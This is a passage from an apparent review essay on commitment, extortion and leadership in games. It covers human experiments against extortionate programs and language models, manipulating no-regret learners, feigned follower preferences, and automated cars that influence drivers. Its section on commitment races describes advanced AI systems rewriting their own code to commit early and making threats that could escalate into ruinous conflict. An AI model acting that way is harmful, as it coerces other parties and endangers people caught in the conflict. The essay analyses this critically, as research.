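| Mild generosity | 30 | 23.5 |
| Strong generosity | 30 | 23.7 |

The extortionate programs earned more than the students they faced, and well above the 10 cents that each side gets from mutual defection. But students cooperated in only 34.2 per cent of rounds against extortion, compared with 67.7 per cent against generosity. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion never cooperated, while only one of the 30 facing generosity never did.

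Against strong extortion, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often earned about 1.1 cents less per round and reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues interpret refusing to cooperate as costly punishment. More than half of the participants said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

However, some of the students may have been copying the program's last move rather than punishing anyone. The students cooperated 81.1 per cent of the time after the program had cooperated and 22 per cent after it had defected. Someone who copies the last move will rarely cooperate with a program that often defects, and may never discover that steady cooperation would earn more.

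Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, tested whether students would cooperate more if they had longer to learn and knew what they were facing. The 256 students, in Hangzhou, China, played against either the strongly extortionate program or the strongly generous one. The experimenters told half the students that their opponent was a fixed computer program and the other half only that it was fixed.

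| What students knew | Rounds | Which program earned more |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed opponent | 60 | Generous |
| A fixed opponent | 500 | Generous, by a wider margin |
| A fixed computer program | 60 | No significant difference |
| A fixed computer program | 500 | Extortionate |

In the last case, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 per round and the generous one 2.26. Students cooperated about equally often with both, at 68 and 65 per cent, so the extortionate program earned more by taking a larger share of the combined payoff. Cooperation with it rose from 56 per cent in the first 100 rounds to 76 per cent in the last 100. In the final 60 rounds, the program averaged 3.13, more than the 3 it would have earned from constant mutual cooperation. The rules that the programs enforce imply that students averaged about 1.65 per round against the extortionate program and 2.75 against the generous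 one.

People needed time to learn, but more rounds alone did not help the extortioner. Students who played 500 rounds without knowing that their opponent was a computer cooperated less with it as the game went on. Knowing that the opponent was a computer was not enough in 60 rounds either.

Wang and colleagues suggest that knowing the opponent is a machine matters because people are less inclined to demand fairness from one. But this knowledge could also make the commitment more believable. A student who hears "fixed opponent" may imagine one particular person who will eventually give in. Refusing to cooperate is then a reasonable bargaining move, especially in a long game, whereas it only loses money against a program that nobody will change.

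The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the students who learned that the opponent was a machine also had better reason to think its strategy would never change. Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would respond the same way to a human who had to follow a fixed strategy. A human leader could get the same result by committing more firmly if people yield because they believe the commitment, but not if they yield because they mind unfairness less when it comes from a machine.

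### When the extortioner is a person

People also give in to other people. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) formed 46 groups in which one student played separate prisoner's dilemmas against two partners. In 29 of the groups, this central player could also replace one partner every ten rounds with someone who was sitting out and earning nothing.

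The experimenters counted a central player as an extortioner if the player cooperated at least 10 per cent less than the partners but still made it worthwhile for them to cooperate. Only one of the 17 central players who could not replace partners was an extortioner, compared with 13 of the 29 who could. These 13 earned 27.1 cents per game, while the other 16 earned 22.1. The extortioners' partners earned 16.1 cents instead of 22.1. Only a few partners tried to resist, and the central player usually replaced them soon afterwards.

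The comparison between the 13 and the 16 probably makes extortion look more successful than it is. A player counts as an extortioner only if the partners keep cooperating more than that player does, so someone who tried extortion and met firm resistance would not count. The effect of the right to replace partners is more convincing, because the experimenters decided which groups had that right.

None of these central players had committed to a rule. They could extort because refusing them cost their partners more. A student who refused to cooperate with a program still earned at least 10 cents per round by defecting, whereas a replaced partner earned nothing for at least ten rounds. In Harsanyi's terms, the right to replace partners increased the strength of the central player's power.

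*Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) reports an experiment that focuses more closely on commitment. In the game, the follower does best by cooperating when the leader is more than 25 per cent likely to cooperate. A leader can therefore cooperate in half the rounds, for example, and exploit the follower in the rest. Players met a new partner in each round. Some followers saw only what the leader had done in the previous round, while others saw how often the leader had cooperated so far.

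Followers who see only the leader's last action can't punish a leader for cooperating less often than before. Theory therefore predicts that leaders can get more than the mutual cooperation payoff of 4 only if followers see how often the leader has cooperated. In the experiment, none of the 27 leaders whose followers saw only the last action did so, compared with 10 of the 29 whose followers saw the frequency. In another version, leaders chose a probability of cooperating at the start and a computer carried it out. When followers could see that probability, 17 of 29 leaders succeeded. These results support Conitzer's point that a leader can build a reputation only for what followers can observe.

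But their success was modest. When followers could see the leader's probability of cooperating, about half of the leaders set it at 75 per cent, far above the minimum needed to keep followers cooperating. Leaders who decided round by round often asked for more than their followers would accept, and half of them earned 3.84 or less even when followers could see how often the leader cooperated.

### Unfair offers from computers

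The proposer in an ultimatum game is a leader who makes a one-off commitment. If the responder refuses the offer, both get nothing, and the proposer cannot then change it. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, but people often reject small offers, mainly to punish the proposer. In *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, participants rejected 33.3 per cent of unfair offers in the usual game, but only 6.5 per cent when the proposer would keep the money even if they refused.

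A computer has no use for money, so people should have less reason to punish it by rejecting its offers. The evidence is mixed. In *Money talks*, participants rejected 34 per cent of proposals from people and 18 per cent of those from computers. Participants in *Gut feelings and the reaction to perceived inequity* also rejected more unfair offers from people than from computers, although a second statistical method did not confirm that the difference was specific to unfair offers. *There's Something about a Fair Split* found a much smaller gap, with participants rejecting 33.2 per cent of unfair offers when the proposer had chosen them and 30.5 per cent when a computer had taken over the choice. *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game* found no real difference, as participants accepted 53 per cent of offers from computers and 52 per cent of those from people.

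Expectations about AI may also play a part. In *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making*, Vijayakumar, Yang and DeFranza (2026) asked people to rate how decisions are made on a scale from 1 (feeling) to 9 (reason). The average was 4.33 for a typical person and 8.35 for AI. In a single ultimatum game, people who thought they faced an AI moved closer to the choice that maximises money, and their belief that AI is rational accounted for part of the shift. The stakes were tiny, with the proposer offering 10 cents out of a dollar, according to UCD Michael Smurfit Graduate Business School's *People act more rationally when interacting with AI*.

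People do resist an AI when they think refusing will change it. Participants in *Humans forgo reward to instill fairness into AI* accepted fewer unfair offers when they knew their choices would train an AI, even one they would never meet again. This makes it less likely that people stop caring about fairness when a machine is involved. It also fits the idea that the students in Hangzhou gave in partly because they knew the program would not change.

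### Bargaining with language models

Recent experiments let people bargain with language models, or with players they believe to be AI. In March 2026, 78 people at the University of Osaka divided 100 points with another person or with GPT-5.4 (Fu, Hanaki and Wang 2026, *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*). The players took turns making offers for up to three stages. With each delay, the first player's points lost 40 per cent of their value and the second player's lost 60 per cent.

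If both players care only about points, the first player should offer 16. In the third stage, the first player could demand all 100 points, which would be worth 36 to it after two delays. The second player would therefore have to offer it 60 points in the second stage, which would also be worth 36 to it after one delay. That would leave the second player with 40 points, worth only 16 to it after the delay, so it should accept 16 at the start.

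GPT-5.4 was far less demanding, opening with an offer of 40 in 253 of 260 cases. Participants accepted 86 per cent of its unfair offers (those below 50), almost the same as the 85.3 per cent they accepted from people. Those who refused 40 could not gain by refusing, because even all 100 points in the next stage would be worth only 40 to them.

In a third version of the experiment, participants learned that their own pay might depend on what an AI agent had earned from someone else. They could infer that the points they gave an AI might go to another person, and they accepted 97.6 per cent of its unfair offers. Fu and colleagues suggest that participants accepted because refusing could now hurt someone else. That person had no part in making the offer, so people might respond differently to a company that profits from its own AI's demands. The result also rests on only 3 refusals, compared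 with 18 in the version without a beneficiary. Each version had 26 participants.

Results for responders differ across studies. In a 2025 experiment with repeated ultimatum games that Fu and colleagues review, Borthakur and co-authors found that people rejected disadvantageous offers from AI more often than similar ones from humans. In *Ultimatum Bargaining*, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues found that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, but were more willing to give up money when a person benefited from the algorithm's earnings.

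People seem to be less generous to AI when they set the terms themselves. The participants in Osaka offered other people 41.7 points on average and GPT-5.4 38.2. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) isolated the effect of the label by using only human players and presenting some of them to the others as AI. Groups of three divided 12 points, and any two players could agree on a division without the third. In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18 per cent less than those labelled as human. Human-labelled players who faced one opponent with each label initially offered 3.33 points to the "human" and 2.39 to the "AI".

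The gap barely changed over ten rounds and was almost as large when players read that the AI was acting for a person. Most of it came from the AI getting worse terms rather than being excluded. Godazgar and colleagues could not tell whether people thought an AI deserved less or expected it to accept less. Either way, a machine that faces weaker resistance to its demands may still do worse when the other side makes the offers.

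None of this shows how people respond to a greedy language model, because an offer of 40 out of 100 is close to what people offer one another, and some models in *How does AI distribute the pie?* gave away more than half. The extortionate programs remain a harder test of how people respond to a machine leader, although they couldn't explain, argue or adapt their demands to the person they faced.

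### Small stakes and captive followers

The sums in these experiments were small enough that many people could afford to object. In *Money talks*, participants rejected 56 per cent of unfair offers when the stakes were low and 38 per cent when they were high. People may therefore resist less when refusing means losing a job or a home. But they may also try harder to resist when more is at stake, by looking for allies or going to court, which the experiments didn't allow.

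Most of the followers were also students. A generous program earned more than an extortionate one against both German biology students and students in Hangzhou, over 60 rounds in which they didn't know what they were playing against, so that result does not depend on one country. The effect of knowing that the leader is a computer has less support, because Wang and colleagues tested it over 500 rounds at a single university. Godazgar and colleagues recruited a much larger sample online, but only in the United States, and they note that responses to artificial partners vary between countries.

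Followers facing the extortionate programs could not leave the game, and Wang and colleagues point out that without that option a person cannot avoid extortion by such a program. In a 2022 experiment by Erlei and co-authors, which Fu and colleagues also review, responders could choose whom to face, and many preferred a human to an AI even when the choice cost them money.

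## Followers who learn, misreport their preferences or commit first

The students in Hangzhou gave in to the extortionate program only after hundreds of rounds, so a leader's gain can depend on how its follower learns. Repeated play also gives a follower ways to resist that have nothing to do with fairness. It can act as if it had different preferences, so that the leader commits to the wrong strategy, or it can commit first.

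### Leading a follower that learns

Sellers on sites such as Amazon and eBay use algorithms to make the same decision repeatedly. In *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) reviews methods for such decisions and judges them by their regret. Regret is what the learner would have earned by playing its best single action in every round, minus what it actually earned, taking the other player's moves as given. A learner is called no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever the other player does.

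One such method, exponential weights, gives each action a weight that grows with the payoffs the action would have earned so far. It then picks each action with probability proportional to its weight. It has to randomise, as in matching pennies, so that an opponent can't predict its choice.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) that a leader can get almost its Stackelberg payoff against any no-regret learner, as long as none of the learner's actions is redundant (never better than some mixture of the others). The leader plays its best commitment in every round, adjusted slightly to avoid a tie. In the game with four outcomes, it can play Up with probability 0.49. Left then earns the learner 0.02 less per round than Right, on average, so a no-regret learner can play Left in only a vanishing share of rounds, and the leader's average payoff approaches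 2.49.

This learner doesn't need to see the commitment or believe in it, because it reacts only to payoffs. But it may take a long time to react to small differences. Hartline's bound for exponential weights guarantees that the learner plays Left in at most a tenth of the rounds only if the game lasts about 700,000 rounds. If the leader plays Up with probability 0.4 instead, the learner loses 0.2 each time it plays Left, and about 7,000 rounds are enough.

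### Getting more than the Stackelberg payoff

Against some no-regret learners, a leader can do better still by changing its behaviour partway through. Deng and colleagues show this with a game like the following:

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Middle | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Leader plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

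The leader wants the follower to answer Bottom with Right, but a follower that expects Bottom more than half the time prefers Middle. The most the leader can get by committing is therefore 0.

Suppose the follower learns by always playing the action that would have earned it the most so far. The leader plays Top for 1,000 rounds and then Bottom for 1,000.

| Rounds | Leader | Learner | Leader's payoff per round | Learner's payoff per round |
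|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | Top | Left | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1,001–1,100 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −1 |
| 1,101–2,000 | Bottom | Right | 2 | 0 |

If the learner had always played Middle, its total after the first 1,000 rounds would be −1,000. Middle then gains one unit in every round of Bottom, so it catches up with Right only in the last round. The leader averages 0.9. The learner ends with a total of 0, the same as if it had always played Middle or always played Right, so it has no regret. Real no-regret learners shift more gradually, but the same plan works against exponential weights and any other mean-based learner, meaning one that rarely plays an action whose past record is clearly worse than the best.

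A stricter measure, swap regret, would reveal this mistake. It compares the learner's earnings with what it would have earned by consistently replacing each action with another. Here the learner could have gained 900 by playing Middle instead of Right. A learner with no swap regret in effect keeps a separate tally for the rounds in which it plays each action. When it starts playing Right, the tally for those rounds immediately shows that Middle would do better.

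Deng and colleagues proved that, in the long run, a leader can't average more than its Stackelberg payoff per round against a learner with no swap regret. If we group the rounds by the learner's action, the frequencies of the leader's actions within each group amount to a mixed commitment, and the learner's action must be close to a best response to it. The leader's average payoff in each group is therefore at most about its Stackelberg payoff.

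The leader also can't get this extra payoff in constant-sum games, or when the learner has only two actions, since with two actions a learner with no ordinary regret has no swap regret either. In the game with four outcomes, 2.5 is still the most the leader can get.

This protection is easy to get in simple games, since a standard construction turns any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret. A learner without it can lose heavily. Hartline describes a result in which a seller takes the entire surplus from a buyer that uses a mean-based algorithm. For games where players have private information or move several times, *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) identifies the stronger condition that a learner needs and gives efficient algorithms that meet it.

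A leader may face many learners at once, as the owner of an online marketplace does. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which two no-regret learners hold the leader below its Stackelberg payoff. Facing several learners can also help the leader. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) showed that the marketplace owner may gain by varying its strategy over time even if every seller's algorithm has no swap regret, which would protect a seller facing the owner alone. They designed algorithms that prevent this if all the sellers use them, but the algorithms have to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. They also proved that no fast method can prevent it in all games unless there is also a fast way to find Nash equilibria.

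It isn't obvious which player leads in these games. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) treats the choice of a learning algorithm as a commitment that the other player responds to. On this view, a company that switches its pricing software to a no-swap-regret algorithm is acting as the leader.

Steering a learner can also make the learner better off. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, simulated a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two players that gradually adjusted their strategies. When both players accepted only changes that raised their own payoffs, about 6 per cent of runs ended in mutual cooperation. When one player aimed for a high joint payoff and a small difference between the two payoffs, most runs ended in mutual cooperation. That player began to cooperate conditionally, which made cooperation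 profitable for its selfish partner.

### Baiting an optimistic follower

Some popular learning methods have no guarantee against an opponent that changes its behaviour. The upper confidence bound method (UCB), for example, assumes that each action's average payoff stays the same. It plays the action with the highest score, which is the action's average payoff so far plus a bonus that is larger for actions it has tried less often.

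In July 2026, Kocabay, Yalçın and Akkuş (2026), in *Optimism as a Vulnerability*, studied a leader that first makes one action very rewarding for such a follower and then exploits the follower's attachment to it. One of their tests used this game, with names added:

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Bait | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Leader plays Squeeze | 1, 0.45 | 0, 0.55 |

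The leader played Bait for 1,000 rounds, then switched to Squeeze. The follower would now have earned more from Right, but it kept playing Left for another 3,526 rounds because its average for Left was still high.

The follower's long memory seems more at fault than its optimism, which Kocabay and colleagues blame. The bonus is always larger for the action tried less often, and here it eventually sent the follower back to Right. A follower that relied on averages alone would have stayed with Left forever, since 0.45 is better than the 0 it had recorded for Right.

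The leader's gain from deception is also doubtful. The deceptive leader earned 150,188 over 200,000 rounds, 55,179 more than a leader that used its optimal commitment from the start. But that commitment (playing Bait one time in eleven) left the follower indifferent, and the follower played Left only about half the time. If the follower had always played Left, the committed leader would have earned about 181,800. A leader could also have earned nearly 160,000 without deception by playing Bait a fifth of the time, which would have made Left clearly better for the follower.

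In randomly generated games, baiting the follower cut the leader's total payoff from 9,897 to 2,107, and in simulated security games it made almost no difference. A follower that checked for sudden drops in its payoff escaped the trap after three rounds. A leader can trap a UCB follower, but these tests give little reason to expect that this will usually benefit the leader.

### Feigned preferences

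Leaders often have to learn the follower's payoffs from its behaviour. A follower that knows this can behave as if it had different payoffs.

Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, give the example of a ranger who can patrol one of two areas and a poacher who chooses where to hunt:

| | Poacher hunts in area 1 | Poacher hunts in area 2 |
|---|---|---|
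| Ranger patrols area 1 | 1, −1 | −1, 1/3 |
| Ranger patrols area 2 | −1, 3 | 0.99, −1 |

If the ranger knows these payoffs, she patrols area 1 three quarters of the time. Both areas are then worth 0 to the poacher. He breaks the tie in her favour by hunting in area 1, and she gets 0.5. But she thinks she may be facing another type of poacher, who values a successful hunt at 1 in either area. Against that type, her best commitment is to divide her time equally, which gives her 0.

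Suppose the ranger tries to find out which type of poacher she faces by patrolling area 1 60 per cent of the time and watching where he hunts. The real poacher would get 0.6 in area 1 and −0.2 in area 2, so he would normally choose area 1, while the other type would choose area 2. If the real poacher also goes to area 2, he gives up 0.8 on each hunt during the test, but the ranger then settles on equal patrols, and he can get 1 per hunt in area 1 from then on.

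| | Ranger's payoff | Poacher's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous game | About 0 | 0 |
| Ranger leads and knows the poacher's payoffs | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ranger leads and the poacher imitates the other type | 0 | 1 |

The ranger still moves first, but the poacher has determined what she commits to. She loses her whole gain from leading, and he does better than he would if nobody led.

The ranger can protect herself in this case by spending slightly more than half her time in area 1 whenever the poacher seems to be the other type. That type then strictly prefers area 2, so an imitator must hunt there too or give himself away. Hunting there would get him about −1/3, so he does better to be honest. This strategy lowers the ranger's payoff by only about 0.005 when she really faces the other type. But Gan and colleagues proved that, in general, even approximating the best single commitment for each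 apparent type is NP-hard.

A follower that feigns different preferences can help both sides. Gan and colleagues mention a prisoner's dilemma in which the follower pretends to value mutual cooperation more than it does. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the follower acts as if mutual cooperation were worth 5.1 to it instead of 3. It will then cooperate only if the leader cooperates with probability at least 10/11. The leader's best commitment is to cooperate with probability exactly 10/11, which gives the leader about 3.18 and the follower about 2.73, where both would otherwise get 1.

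Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, found that a follower who misreports its payoffs can bring about any combination of a commitment and a response that gives the leader at least its maximin payoff, the most the leader can guarantee itself whatever the follower does. The follower does this by acting as if it would respond to every other commitment in a way that hurts the leader. A computer can find the follower's best false payoffs quickly.

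The earlier limit on a leader that commits to a rule applies here with the roles reversed. A follower that consistently fakes its preferences is in effect following such a rule, and the leader adapts to it. In the game with four outcomes, the follower could pretend to prefer Right only when Down was almost certain. The leader would then commit to Down and get 2 instead of 2.5, while the follower would get 1 instead of 0.5.

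Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* that a follower who doesn't know the leader's payoffs at the start can still find its best deception efficiently, by trying out different false payoffs and seeing how the leader responds. On an online platform, the follower could do this by opening several accounts. Chen and colleagues also note an earlier result that, in security games under mild assumptions, the attacker does best by making the game look zero-sum, which leaves the defender with only its maximin payoff.

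These results assume that the follower can keep up any pretence for as long as it needs to. But a pretence often lowers the follower's payoff in every round, as it did during the ranger's test, and an impatient follower may not think it worthwhile. Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, limited the total amount by which the follower can depart from its short-term best response. If the limit is zero, the leader's cumulative loss from not knowing the follower's type can be kept to logarithmic growth in the number of rounds. If the limit grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so does the loss. They also constructed a case in which a little manipulation helps the leader by offsetting a bias in its estimates.

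### Refusing to look

In the duopoly, the follower earns 36 under the leader's commitment and 64 without it, so it would like to be unable to look.

Refusing to observe the leader's output works only if the follower commits to the refusal, and the leader knows about it, before the leader produces. If the leader has already produced 12 and the follower produces 8 without looking, the follower earns 32, less than if it had looked and produced 6. The leader's profit also falls, from 72 to 48. A follower that benefits from being led, such as a firm that can undercut a rival's high price, has no reason to refuse.

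A more aggressive option for the second firm is to commit first. If it has already signed contracts to supply 12 units when the would-be leader chooses its output, the would-be leader's best response is to produce 6. Problems arise when both firms commit and neither can see that the other has done so.

### Two commitments at once

The game of chicken shows how bad this can be. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. With invented payoffs:

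| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| First driver goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If one driver visibly throws out the steering wheel, the other has to swerve, and the driver without a wheel gets a payoff of 1. A driver who knows that an automated car always brakes doesn't need to throw out the wheel. If both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

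In the simultaneous game's symmetric equilibrium, each driver goes straight with probability 0.1, they crash in 1 per cent of games, and each has an expected payoff of −0.1. Suppose there is also a stage before the drive in which each driver can throw out the steering wheel, without seeing whether the other is doing the same. In the symmetric equilibrium, each now throws out the wheel with probability about 0.11. The chance of a crash doubles to about 2 per cent, and each driver's expected payoff falls to about −0.2. A driver benefits from being the only one able to commit, but in this equilibrium both are worse off than if neither could.

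### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that advanced AI systems could face this problem on a much larger scale. The argument concerns consequentialists, which Kokotajlo defines narrowly as agents that choose actions entirely for their expected consequences:

1. Such an agent gives in to a credible commitment, because by then giving in has the best consequences.
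2. It also makes threats and demands of its own whenever it expects others to give in.
3. Each agent therefore wants to commit before it learns what the others have committed to, and while they can still learn about its own commitment.
4. This puts pressure on all of them to commit early, before they have thought carefully about what they are committing to.

Who leads depends on what each agent knows when it commits, not on who commits first in time. An agent that works out another's commitment by reasoning is in the same position as one that has seen it.

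Agents that mean to be fair could still end up in conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies but define bullying differently. For example, suppose they must divide 100 hours on a computer, and the first can use at most 50. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two gains, gives each of them 50 hours. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, gives the first about 33 and the second about 67. If the first insists on 50 and the second on 67, each will see the other as the bully.

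One possible defence is to refuse unfair demands some of the time. Suppose two agents divide 10 units and the follower considers 5 fair. If the leader demands 6, the follower can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that the leader receives slightly less than 5 on average. The leader then gains nothing by asking for more, however early it commits. If the first AI system above used this policy, it would accept the second's demand nearly three quarters of the time, so their disagreement would no longer make conflict certain.

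But a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense can't follow this policy unless it has bound itself in advance. If it faces a demand for 6, it gets 4 by accepting and 0 by refusing. The defence therefore works for agents that are disposed to refuse, as many people in the ultimatum experiments were, but the argument for commitment races doesn't apply to such agents. Whether that argument applies to future AI systems depends on how developers build and train them.

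Threats and ruinous fights are fairly rare among people, but Kokotajlo gives two reasons why the danger may be greater with AI systems. People can't commit themselves at will, whereas an AI system might do so by changing its own code, and a concern for reputation may restrain an AI system less.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that a superintelligent AI could resist by not simulating the other agent until it had made its own commitment. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now defends the weaker claim that the proposal could stop slightly incompatible commitments from escalating into disaster.

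Agents could also agree to wait for some time after announcing a commitment before it becomes binding, so that they could withdraw commitments that clash. But they would have to be bound to wait, and an agent that expects others to wait could gain by secretly binding itself at once.

### Agreements among several leaders

Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2019), in *Be a Leader or Become a Follower*, modelled potential leaders who can first negotiate a joint plan, which may use a mediator to instruct each player. Each leader in turn either stays in or opts out and becomes a follower. Those who stay in are bound to obey the mediator, while followers obey only if it is in their interest.

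A plan is stable if no leader gains by opting out while the others stay in. Castiglioni and colleagues proved that every game has a stable plan. In chicken, the mediator could toss a coin to decide who goes straight. The driver told to swerve does so willingly, since the other is going straight. Each driver's expected payoff is 0, which is better than −0.1. If the mediator tosses the same coin no matter who opts out, neither driver gains by opting out.

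Stronger requirements cannot always be met. Castiglioni and colleagues found a game with three leaders in which no plan stays both stable and efficient after every sequence of departures. A plan is efficient here if no stable alternative would help one remaining leader without hurting another. They also point out that an exact equilibrium may not exist in earlier models of security games, where several defenders commit without coordinating.

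Their leaders also decide in turn, and everyone sees each decision. In a commitment race, the agents commit before they can meet this way.

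## AI systems as leaders in dealings with people

Most automated systems in use today deal with people, rather than with other AI systems as in a commitment race. Some of them already commit or move first, on the road, in online shops and in conversation.

### Cars that plan around a driver's response

Self-driving cars have traditionally predicted where other vehicles will go and kept out of their way. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) starts from the fact that other drivers react to what the car does. A car that needs to change lanes can edge into the next lane and expect the driver there to make room.

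Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, describes the method in detail. It has two stages:

1. Researchers record people driving in a simulator and apply inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to the payoffs that would explain it. This gives a formula for how a driver weighs speed against collisions and leaving the lane.
2. On the road, the car considers a plan for the next few moments, works out the driver's best response to it, and adjusts the plan to raise its own payoff. It carries out the first step of the plan and then starts again.

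Sadigh chose a leader–follower game because the full game, in which each side reasons about the other's reasoning, is too hard to compute in real time, and because people tend not to play Nash equilibria in everyday tasks. The model assumes that the driver foresees the car's plan and responds to it. This is a strong assumption, but it is more plausible when the plan covers only a moment or two.

To improve its plan, the car has to know how the driver's best response would shift if the plan changed slightly. Write *u* for the car's plan, *v* for the driver's and *F* for the driver's payoff. At a best response the slope of *F* in *v* is zero, and it must stay zero as *u* changes, so

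d*v*/d*u* = −(∂²*F*/∂*u*∂*v*) / (∂²*F*/∂*v*²).

In the duopoly, the follower's profit is *r* × (24 − *q* − *r*), so the two second derivatives are −1 and −2, and the formula gives −1/2. The follower cuts half a unit for each unit the leader adds. When both firms produce 8, a small increase would add nothing to the leader's profit if the follower's output stayed fixed. Because the follower cuts its output, the increase adds profit at a rate of 4 per unit, and the leader keeps expanding until it produces 12. The car makes the same calculation with steering and acceleration in place of output.

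Sadigh had ten licensed drivers use a simple simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The experiment compared a car rewarded only for driving fast and safely with one also rewarded for something the human driver did.

| Bonus for | What the car did | What the drivers did |
|---|---|---|
| A slower human driver | Merged in front | Slowed down |
| The driver moving left, or right | Blocked two lanes | Moved into the third |
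| The driver crossing a junction first | Backed up slightly | Went first more often |

All three effects were statistically significant, although real drivers didn't behave exactly as the model predicted. The car's planning produced the manoeuvres, which nobody had programmed. The car had power over these drivers by Dahl's measure. The study didn't measure the leader's gain, though, because it compared two cars with different aims rather than the same car with and without the lead. How the drivers fared depended entirely on the bonus. With the first bonus the car slowed them down, and with the last it let them through.

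The driver model is less accurate than these results suggest. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, rebuilt the model and tested it on recordings of highway traffic, where it predicted the right manoeuvre only 40 per cent of the time. A car can still make a driver brake by cutting in, since almost any driver model would predict that response, but subtler plans need more accurate predictions. One alternative is to measure responses directly. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, fitted people's acceleration in a simulator as a linear function of what the automated car did. Drivers responded significantly differently to cars that yielded, cars that didn't and cars that adapted to them.

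### Influence that wears off

Drivers meet automated cars repeatedly. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) tested a car using this kind of planning with 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator. Each participant met the car 36 times, on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The car's aim was to slow the human driver down without a collision. Participants earned points for making progress, staying on the road and not crashing.

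At first the car succeeded. By the end, the online participants chose to pass it significantly more often, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded to begin with. The drivers in the simulator got significantly further along the road. They had all practised without automated cars until they reached expert scores, so they probably hadn't just become better at driving.

The car treated each encounter as a new game with the same follower, but the human driver remembered the earlier ones. A driver who knows that the car is about to merge can speed up before it does, and so move first.

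The result may reflect this car's goal more than influence in general. Apart from avoiding a crash, the car's goal was the opposite of the driver's, and a leader gains little from a follower with whom it shares so few interests. Drivers would have had less reason to unlearn their response if the car had let them go first. Sagheb and colleagues propose a planner that works across encounters and treats the driver's way of responding as a hidden state that changes with the car's behaviour. In tests with 11 people facing a drone and 20 driving beside a simulated car, it kept its influence better than existing methods over more than 25 interactions. That helps the car, but it is bad for drivers if the car's aim is still to slow them down.

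A leader's influence should last longer when experience teaches people to respond as the leader wants. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020) describes a planner that controls the routes of many automated cars while human drivers take whichever road is quickest. The planner can send some automated cars down the longer road to clear the shorter one, and compensate their passengers with lower fares. In simulations, average delay in the best equilibrium with altruistic cars was a quarter of that in the worst equilibrium with selfish cars. Some of that improvement may come from reaching a better equilibrium rather than from the planner's leadership.

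### The car that always stops

*When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023) reports a driving-simulator study in which an automated car and a human driver met at a junction where both had yield signs. The car sometimes decided not to yield, but it made an emergency stop if the driver didn't stop either. A driver who has learned this has no reason to give way.

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) applies this reasoning to pedestrians. An earlier summary, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016), compares a crosswalk to the game of chicken. Pedestrians today usually wait even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose and the driver may be drunk or distracted. An automated car is never drunk or distracted, and it obeys the law, so pedestrians can step out with impunity if they leave it enough distance to brake.

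A small doubt about whether a car will stop can be enough to keep pedestrians on the kerb. Suppose, for illustration, that crossing ahead of a car is worth 1 to a pedestrian, waiting is worth 0, and being hit is worth −1,000. The pedestrian steps out only if the chance that the car won't stop is below 1 in 1,001. A driver who would always brake for a pedestrian he saw, but who fails to look one time in 500, therefore makes everyone wait. His inattention works like a mixed commitment, though he never chose it and wouldn't want to carry it out. A reliable automated car lacks this advantage, and its maker could restore it only by programming the car to hit a small fraction of the people who step out in front of it.

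The pedestrian leads on the street, because stepping off the kerb is a visible move that is hard to take back, and the car responds to it. But the car's maker committed earlier to the rule that the car stops for anyone in its way, and pedestrians respond to that rule by crossing. The maker is a leader that has made a commitment its followers can exploit, like a player who commits to showing heads in matching pennies. Unlike that player, the maker has good reasons for its commitment, since the alternative is to injure people.

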